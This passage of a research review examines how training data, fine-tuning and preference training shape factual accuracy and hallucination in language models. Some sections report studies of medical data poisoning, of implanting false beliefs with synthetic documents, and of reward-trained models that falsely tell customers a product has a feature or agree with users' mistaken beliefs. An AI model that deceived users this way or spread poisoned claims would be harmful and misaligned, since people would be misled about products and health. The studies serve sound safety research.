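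Dream gives a better comparison because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, so the two models began with the same stored facts. The gap in hallucination rates is also much smaller, at 3.5 points against 9.2 in the first comparison, as one would expect if differences in stored facts caused much of that larger gap. But turning Qwen2.5 into a diffusion model required further training, which could have damaged some of the stored facts. Training Qwen2.5 on the same additional text with its original left-to-right objective would have controlled for this.

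The test conditions may also have put the diffusion models at a disadvantage. Guo and Tan acknowledge that the models weren't explicitly trained to fill in blocks as long as the 1,024 tokens used in the experiments. They also didn't test faster methods that fill in text block by block and restore some of the left-to-right order. Many of the failures had little to do with incorrect knowledge. In a sample of 200 faulty outputs, 60% of LLaDA's contained meaningless fragments where the model had not finished filling in the text. In 58% of Dream's, the text switched to an unrelated subject, such as a coding tutorial, apparently because the model had filled in a stray word further along and then generated the rest to fit it.

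LLaDA also generated mostly from left to right, even though its design permits any order. Increasing the number of steps from 128 to 1,024 did not change its accuracy score on long answers. Dream filled in tokens in a more varied order, and its accuracy score rose with the number of steps, although the left-to-right Qwen2.5 still scored higher in the main comparison.

Like a left-to-right model, neither diffusion model could change a token once it had filled it in. An early mistake could therefore cause further errors in the text on both sides of it, whereas a left-to-right model can at least add a correction in the next sentence. Because the experiment compares two orders of generation without revision, it doesn't show how well a model that could revise would do. Guo and Tan did not include newer designs such as LLaDA2.1, which can edit tokens they have already produced.

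## What the training data decides

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, so changing the text should change which facts the model gets right, even if the architecture stays the same. Researchers have tested this by varying how often a fact appears and what kind of source states it, and by adding false statements to the text.

### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers with their training data. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they used software to count the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a transformer with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough because only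 a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the associated question.

Two further results suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who could read a relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The experimenters also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter transformer twice, once on a full dataset and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly as the first on questions that had few. The missing text probably caused most of this drop, because both models had the same architecture. However, removing the documents cut the dataset by about 30%, so the second model also trained for fewer steps.

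Large collections of text tend to lack the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in Wikipedia and four other datasets, and the rankings from different datasets correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. Models from two companies that collect their text separately may therefore have similar gaps, whatever their architecture.

Earlier test sets hid much of this problem because most of their questions were about popular subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA to cover a wider range of popularity. Its questions were generated from templates, using facts of 16 kinds drawn at random from Wikidata.

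Later studies have confirmed the effect of frequency with models whose training text is public. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B's accuracy rose with the frequency of the person or thing in question and, less strongly, with the frequency of the particular name used. A model might therefore answer a question about Muhammad Ali but miss the same question when it uses the name Cassius Clay. *Facts in Stats* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments with invented facts that a model needs to see a fact in varied wording rather than repeated in one sentence pattern.

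### Frequency and model size

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured frequency and size together. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software then checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 dense models, the best-fitting formula was

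quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size explained 42.1% of the variation in quality, and the number of publications explained another 17.8%.

According to the formula, a model with a quality score of 0.50 would reach 0.81 with ten times as many parameters, but only 0.61 on a topic with ten times as many publications. New publications mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, so ten times as many publications gives much less than ten times as much exposure to each fact. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that repetition matters less than size.

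Larger models also recalled more obscure work. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest models also failed by repeating references. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

About 40% of the variation remains unexplained, and models of equal size differed by up to 0.23 in quality. Meta's Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models did worse. These families differ in training text, training methods and architectural details, so the study can't show which is responsible. Llama 405B and a fine-tuned copy of it also differed in quality despite sharing an architecture, so architecture can't explain all of these differences. Smith co-founded the company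 whose software graded the references, although his four co-authors checked its grades without him.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the order of the fact.

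| Gemini-3-Pro | Most popular fifth of pages | Least popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

When a model "thinks", it generates intermediate text before it answers. This helped most with rare facts, although the questions required no chain of reasoning. Thinking changes neither the weights nor the architecture, so part of the error rate on rare facts depends on how people run the model.

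Calderon and colleagues conclude that for the strongest models, recall has replaced storage as the main obstacle. Their definitions exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Seeing a hundred words of a Wikipedia article may also help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, although they tried to exclude guessable facts. They measured popularity by page views, which may not match how often a fact appears in the training text.

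### Uneven text and the speed of learning

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that it can help to show a network some facts more often than others. They trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, much as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and tracked what the models learned over time. A model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. It then made almost no visible progress for a long time before it began to learn who was born where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

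The plateau lasts until the model learns to attend to the right words. To predict a birthplace, it needs information from the person's name, but early in training it attends mostly to other words, so its errors produce few useful corrections to the weights that process the name. When the experimenters gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

They then made some people more common than others, with the k-th most common person appearing with a probability proportional to

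1/k^α

Everyone appears equally often at α = 0, while at α = 0.7 the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth most common. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, because a few people appeared often enough for the model to learn how to use a name at all. After the plateau, the unevenness slowed learning because the rarest people appeared too seldom. Training first on a small group and later on everyone equally worked better than keeping one distribution throughout.

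The models began to hallucinate at the same time as they began to recall facts. They confidently predicted wrong details about people who had never appeared in training, though they assigned these predictions somewhat lower probabilities than predictions about familiar people.

### Popular misconceptions

A claim's frequency in the training data improves accuracy only if the claim is true. In Krestnikov's experiments, models usually favoured the more common of two consistent rules, whether or not it was correct. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for the same effect in models trained on ordinary text. It defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer to which a model assigns high probability because of its training text. The benchmark's 817 questions, in 38 categories, invite such answers. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered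 that you may develop arthritis.

With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 58% of the questions, the best result of any model tested. A human participant with internet access scored 94%. Lin and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard for GPT-3 by discarding many that it consistently got right. But the scoring was lenient, since "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

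Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

Small models could have scored well by saying little, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where this wasn't possible. Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. Larger models did better on these questions, which supports the explanation that they had learned more of their training text, including its myths.

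Joshi and colleagues note that a later study found this trend reverses at still larger sizes. When they fine-tuned Alpaca, its scores rose sharply without any change to the network's design. The original trend therefore depended on which models Lin and colleagues tested and how developers had trained them, and wasn't a general property of transformers.

A high score on TruthfulQA has also become harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues published the questions and answers, so newer models may have trained on both. Developers can also correct well-known misconceptions directly. A model could therefore do well on these 817 questions and still repeat errors that nobody has catalogued.

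### Writing style as a cue

The persona hypothesis suggests that a model could avoid some common errors if its training text gave signs of which sources were reliable. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use writing style in this way. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, such as different birth dates and employers. The two sets appeared equally often but in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these texts and checked which version it assigned a higher probability in short, plain sentences.

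| Styles compared | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Each detail had only two versions, so 50% indicates no preference here, unlike in Krestnikov's experiments with random errors. The preference was moderate and varied between kinds of fact. The model favoured newspapers over novels on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. Three other models favoured the same styles, and one of them, Pythia-6.9B, favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time.

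Li and colleagues propose that models favour a style if texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they added texts in a neutral style that supported either the newspaper or the novel version of some people's details. They then tested the model on other people, whose details had no such support. When the added texts supported both styles equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported the novels nine to one, the model preferred the novel version.

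Those results show that a model can learn to discount newspapers as easily as novels. They are weaker evidence about how the original preference arose. The model also learned details from newspaper-style text faster when nothing contradicted them, so part of the preference may exist because plain sentences are easier to learn from than storybook phrasing such as "Once upon a time". The experiments also used fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their explanation during pretraining.

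### Learning which source to believe

Style can make a text both easier to read and more credible, and these effects are hard to separate. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by using random strings of letters as source labels. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on statements that matched made-up aliases with famous people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement carried one of two labels. Separate questions and answers about the aliases always agreed with the statements under the first label and always contradicted those under the second.

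The experimenters then trained the model on new aliases under both labels, without questions or answers to show which statements were right. In later tests, it answered more questions as if the statements under the first label were true. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew when the experimenters asked directly who an alias referred to. The model had evidently learned to give more weight to statements from a source that had been reliable before.

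This can also lead a model to accept errors. In another version, statements with the first label were usually true and statements with the second were usually false. When the labels were right about 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the first label more than true statements with the second, even though the training data contained questions and answers that contradicted the false statements. When the labels gave no information, the model relied on whether a statement agreed with those questions and answers.

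One result doesn't fit well with the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable label. On the direct questions about identity, the model did better with statements under a third label it had never seen than with those under the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, but when they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable label.

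"Reliable" in these experiments means only that the statements helped to predict other parts of the training data. If those parts had contained consistent errors, the model would have learned to favour the source that matched the errors.

### False statements added to pretraining text

Some researchers have changed only the number of false statements in the pretraining text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added false claims about some medical concepts to the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia and Mamba models, and left other concepts alone as controls. Even a small amount of misinformation produced models whose output could endanger patients.

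This result is evidence that a few false claims can harm a model even when its training data contains many more accurate ones. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its text will sometimes generate the rarer, false claims, and will do so more often when the prompt resembles the documents that contained them. The study tested the effect of the text, so it doesn't show whether some architectures resist misinformation better than others.

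The researchers also proposed a safeguard outside the network, similar to the external program that Ackermann and Emanuilov used. It checks a model's output against medical relationships stored in a knowledge graph.

### Whether data and architecture can be separated

Text affects accuracy only through a network, which is a valid objection to all these findings. A network too small to store a fact would gain nothing from seeing it more often, so the effect of frequency depends partly on the network. The objection applies equally to the effects of architecture, which researchers can observe only after training a network on some text.

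The practical question is how much the effect of the text changes from one design to another. An experiment can answer this by varying both. Suppose researchers train a transformer and a state-space model on accurate text, then train fresh copies on text with added errors. The following scores are invented to show two possible outcomes:

| Design | Accurate text | Text with errors, outcome A | Text with errors, outcome B |
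|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| State-space model | 75% | 45% | 65% |

In outcome A, the errors lower each design's accuracy by 30 points, and the transformer is 5 points more accurate on either text. The two effects add up, so it makes sense to report them separately. In outcome B, the errors lower the transformer's accuracy by 30 points and the state-space model's by only 10. No single number then describes the effect of the text, and which design is more accurate depends on the text. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it by subtracting one drop from the other, which gives 0 points in outcome A and 20 in outcome B.

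In Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments, the LLaMA design fell behind the GPT-2 design only when each fact appeared less often, so the effect of architecture depended on the data. The effect of the number format used in training may also depend on how often facts appear, since *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that pretraining with coarse four-bit numbers slows the learning of rare facts.

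Other effects of the training text carry over to different architectures, at least broadly. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases of learning, including the plateau, when they replaced attention with a recurrent layer. The length of the plateau depended more on the distribution of the text than on model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced their labelling effect in a convolutional network that classified images of digits. Neither team set out to compare the strength of the effects across architectures.

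A fuller experiment would train several architectures on the same invented facts, varying how often each fact appeared, whether the errors were random or coherent, and whether a label marked the accurate sources. Random errors would show which architectures cope best with noise. Coherent errors, if they were as common and well sourced as the correct version, would test whether any architecture favours the truth.

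## What fine-tuning and preference training change

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, and developers choose its targets. It can change the facts stored in the weights, or change only which of those facts the model states and how confidently it states them.

### What each stage rewards

Instruction tuning applies the cross-entropy loss to example answers. If an example gives a village's population as 4,312, the loss falls as the model assigns that number more probability, even if the number never appeared in pretraining.

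Preference training starts from comparisons. People or an automated judge pick the better of two answers, and developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, that turns these choices into scores. They then adjust the language model toward answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. If π₀(y) is the old probability of an answer y, r(y) its score and β the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

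π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a shop's assistant answers a question about a phone with "yes, it's waterproof" 20% of the time and "I don't know" 80% of the time. If judges score "yes" higher by 3β, training multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, and the assistant now says "yes" 83% of the time. It has learned nothing about the phone. Truth enters the formula only through the score, so it counts only as far as the judge can detect it and cares about it.

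Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check and score each answer, for example by running code.

### Teaching a model new facts

Instruction-tuning examples often contain facts that the base model lacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others conjectured that such examples teach a model to make things up, because they reward it for making claims it has no basis for.

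In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short questions generated from Wikidata. They first asked the base model each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong (36% of the questions) and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts (24%).

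They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, tuned a copy of the model on each, and tested it on other questions. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the experimenters stopped training at the best score on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the models had learned every example, they did a lot. A linear formula fitted the results well:

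accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. In a training set split evenly between known and unknown examples, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.15 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

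The answers in these training sets were correct, so a model can become less accurate by learning true statements. In the worst case, 50 passes of training on only unknown facts reduced accuracy on highly known facts to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the early stopping point. Tuning on facts that the base model got right with only some of the prompts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% from tuning on highly known facts.

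*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the loss of accuracy on two Qwen models and a Llama model. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 15 points on other facts that the model had previously answered correctly. Training on known facts alone did not lower it.

They doubted that the cause was a learned habit of guessing. To test this, they taught the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had lifelike names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the cause were a habit of guessing or a shortage of storage space, both kinds of name should do equal harm, because the habit should develop equally in both cases and the shortage should depend only on the number of facts. But a million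 lifelike names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale.

Their explanation treats the network as a store of keys and values. Let k_j be the internal key for a new place j, k_h the key for a place the model already knows, and u_y the output direction for an answer y. A training step that teaches the answer a for place j changes the score of y for the known place by

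η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the step size, ū is the average output direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure overlap. The last factor is large when the two places have similar keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its answer for Milan toward Greece, while teaching it the same about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly affects that answer. The loss rose steadily with this overlap. With 10,000 invented places, the loss was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for names with some random parts, and 10.3 for fully lifelike names.

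This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model used to get right, so they would have missed a greater tendency to invent answers to questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that the damage extended to kinds of question absent from the tuning data, which they took as a sign of learned guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 preprint, cites a related effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

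Interference is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention weights also protected old facts, with 93.1% still correct compared with 78.0% under ordinary tuning, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward weights gave almost the same result as ordinary tuning, as one would expect if those layers hold most of the facts.

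The damage was milder on realistic data. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 instruction examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak during training but only 2.6 points below the base model's. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the base model's.

Real example answers contain many claims, some known to the model and some not. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote such answers to vary the share of known claims, tuned Qwen3-4B on each version, and had it write 500 biographies:

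| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Going from no known claims to half made no real difference, unlike in the linear formula. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, so the number of refusals does not explain the difference in results. A likely reason is that when the model knows every stated claim, the example refusals coincide with gaps in its knowledge, so it can learn when to refuse. Adding unknown claims breaks that pattern. If this is right, some of the gain in accuracy must come from refusing to write about obscure people.

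### Rewards for pleasing the user

Preference training can worsen calibration without affecting accuracy. Suppose a base model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions and gets 70% of them right. If judges prefer firm answers, training may raise the probability to 95% while the model still gets 70% right. The best-known real case is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but much less closely after post-training.

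A reward for approval can also change what a model asserts. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues compared Llama models before and after preference training for user satisfaction in a simulated shop. The customer wanted a certain feature and could see only the price, while the assistant had a description of the product. The experimenters varied the description and recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present:

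| Description of the product | Claims before training | Claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Doesn't mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether training had damaged the model's grasp of the descriptions, they also asked about the feature in multiple-choice form and took the probability of each option as the model's "belief". Their Bullshit Index is

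1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and what the model tells the customer. A model that always told customers the opposite of its multiple-choice answers would have r = −1 and an index of 0, so the index measures indifference to the truth, not falsehood. It rose by 0.285 with training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly stopped reporting what it could still work out.

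The prompt contained the facts, so this experiment shows a loss of faithfulness and doesn't test stored knowledge. The set-up also encourages deception, because a customer who can't inspect the product will be satisfied with a false "yes". On a broader set of tasks, each of four types of misleading language increased by 8 to 10 points, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop. Another model did the grading, and human annotators had low agreement on what counted as misleading.

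Training can have a similar effect even when approval isn't an explicit target. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations, had a model rewrite the replies in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten pairs. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average in its main analysis is 7.4.

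The gap widened when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users' mistaken opinions sycophancy.

The models seem to have kept most of their underlying knowledge. Scores on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without changing their weights, also caused more errors, but less consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across architectures, but the four open models they tested are all transformers, so the comparison is between model families and sizes.

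### Rewards for accuracy and abstention

A different reward can push the other way. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0, the model should always guess. With k = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The model stores the same facts under both rewards.

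Gekhman and colleagues taught abstention more directly, by replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy rose from 43.0% on all questions to 61.8% on the 58.7% that the model still answered. Out of 100 questions, correct answers therefore fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers from 57 to about 22. Accuracy on answered questions also stayed at 61.8% after 50 passes over the training data, so the relabelling removed the damage from long training.

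Becker and colleagues' main method, which works on longer answers, tests whether the base model can consistently recall each claim in an example answer and removes the claims that fail. On the biographies, this raised the share of claims that were supported from 36.0% to 56.2%, while refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. A commonly used score rose much further, from 34.1 to 76.4, because it counts a refusal as a fully supported answer. Without the refusals, the scores would be about 34 and 52.

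Refusals can also be mistaken. On questions about invented concepts mixed with real ones, the method raised the model's refusal rate for unanswerable questions from 43.9% to 66.3%. However, the share of its refusals that were for answerable questions also rose, from 21% to 29%.

Few developers release a model at each stage of its post-training, but the non-profit institute Ai2 did so for OLMo 3. Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on these versions. The figures for unsupported claims below follow from their percentages:

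| OLMo 3 7B after | Refusals, of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 4,638 | About 10,500 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | About 6,200 |
| Verifiable rewards | 229 | 4,860 | About 4,500 |

Preference training had the opposite effect here from the one in the simulated shop. The model made far fewer unsupported claims and somewhat more supported ones, so the improvement did not come only from abstaining. On a wider range of subjects, though, the share of claims that were supported rose only from 77.9% to 78.5% over all the training stages. The gain was largest on biographies, many of which are about obscure people.

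### Implanting false beliefs

Fine-tuning can also make a model treat a chosen falsehood as fact, if there is enough training text and it is consistent enough. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens) that all assumed one false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

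The tuned model used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It mostly kept its implanted beliefs when the experimenters told it that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against those beliefs over four turns. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before the answer made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning also changed internal signals. Linear probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A signal that fine-tuning can reverse follows what the model has learned, which supports Levinstein and Herrmann's doubts that such probes detect truth itself. A stricter probe, trained on implanted claims, could still pick out most of the false ones in a smaller model, but it may have relied on a quirk of the documents, which contained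 more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

Some claims were harder to implant. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents was enough to implant more plausible falsehoods, whereas adding documents beyond that range continued to help implant blatant ones.

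*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a 2026 follow-up, tried to avoid a separate training run for each claim. It tuned a model on documents about many false facts, each document opening with a labelled statement of its fact, so that the model would later accept new facts presented under the same label. This method came close to the original on some tests and fell short on others, but acceptance kept rising with the number of training facts.

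### Why some falsehoods are harder to implant

Any learner that weighs new evidence against old would resist the inverse cube law, so a model's resistance to it doesn't by itself show a preference for truth. If a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 on a claim, the documents must supply log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of evidence to make the claim as likely as not. At odds of 1 to 999,999, they must supply about 19.9 bits. The second claim needs about six times as much evidence because earlier text contradicts it more strongly, and the calculation would be the same if the earlier text were wrong.

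Slocum and colleagues' results mostly fit this account. Before training the model on the documents, they measured how much probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across 24 claims, this probability predicted how well the training instilled each claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, whereas source labels did have an effect in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

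The experimenters chose surprising events that happened after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which those events hadn't happened. Before any further training, the model often favoured the false versions because they were more plausible given what it had already learned.

The r² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and a weak preference for truth could account for some of it. All 24 claims were false, so the main experiment can't show whether an equally implausible true claim would have been easier to implant. For arbitrary names, the renaming argument rules out a built-in preference for the true one. The law of gravity is a less clear case. The true law agrees with many other statements about physics, so resistance to a false version could reflect a preference for consistency.

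### How to recognise a post-training effect

If post-training causes an effect, the effect should appear or grow between the base model and the tuned one, change direction when the training target does, and yield to further training. The evidence for each mark varies:

| Effect | Appears with tuning | Changes direction with the target | Further training removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts lost after learning new ones (Gekhman and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: known facts alone cause no loss | Not tested, though self-distillation largely prevents it |
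| False product claims (Liang and colleagues) | Yes, from a lower starting rate | Not tested within the study | Not tested |
| Errors of warm models (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Yes, from a lower starting rate | Largely, with a cold tone | Not tested |
| Implanted beliefs (Slocum and colleagues) | Yes, for most claims | Not tested on the same claims | Not tested |

If an effect first appears after tuning, the tuning triggered it, but the architecture may still determine its size. Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved faithfulness more in most transformers than in recurrent models, although the models' tuning data differed. The starting model also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues started with models that developers had already tuned, so their results show the effect of additional training and don't show how the base models would have behaved.

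Tuning the same model towards different targets gives stronger evidence, because the architecture stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues tuned two of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct tone. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. If the architecture, or fine-tuning in general, had caused the warm models' errors, the cold models should have made them too. The contrast between the simulated shop and OLMo 3 supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly, because the models, data and tests all differed.

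None of these studies directly tested whether further training removes the effect. Liang and colleagues' model would be a good one to test, because penalising false product claims in a new round of training should reduce them if the reward caused them. Even so, a successful reversal would show only that the effect lies in the weights. Pretraining also shapes the weights, and the false cake temperature replaced a fact learned in pretraining. Failure to reverse an effect wouldn't show that the architecture caused it either, because a model that has lost a fact may need to see it again before it can recall it.
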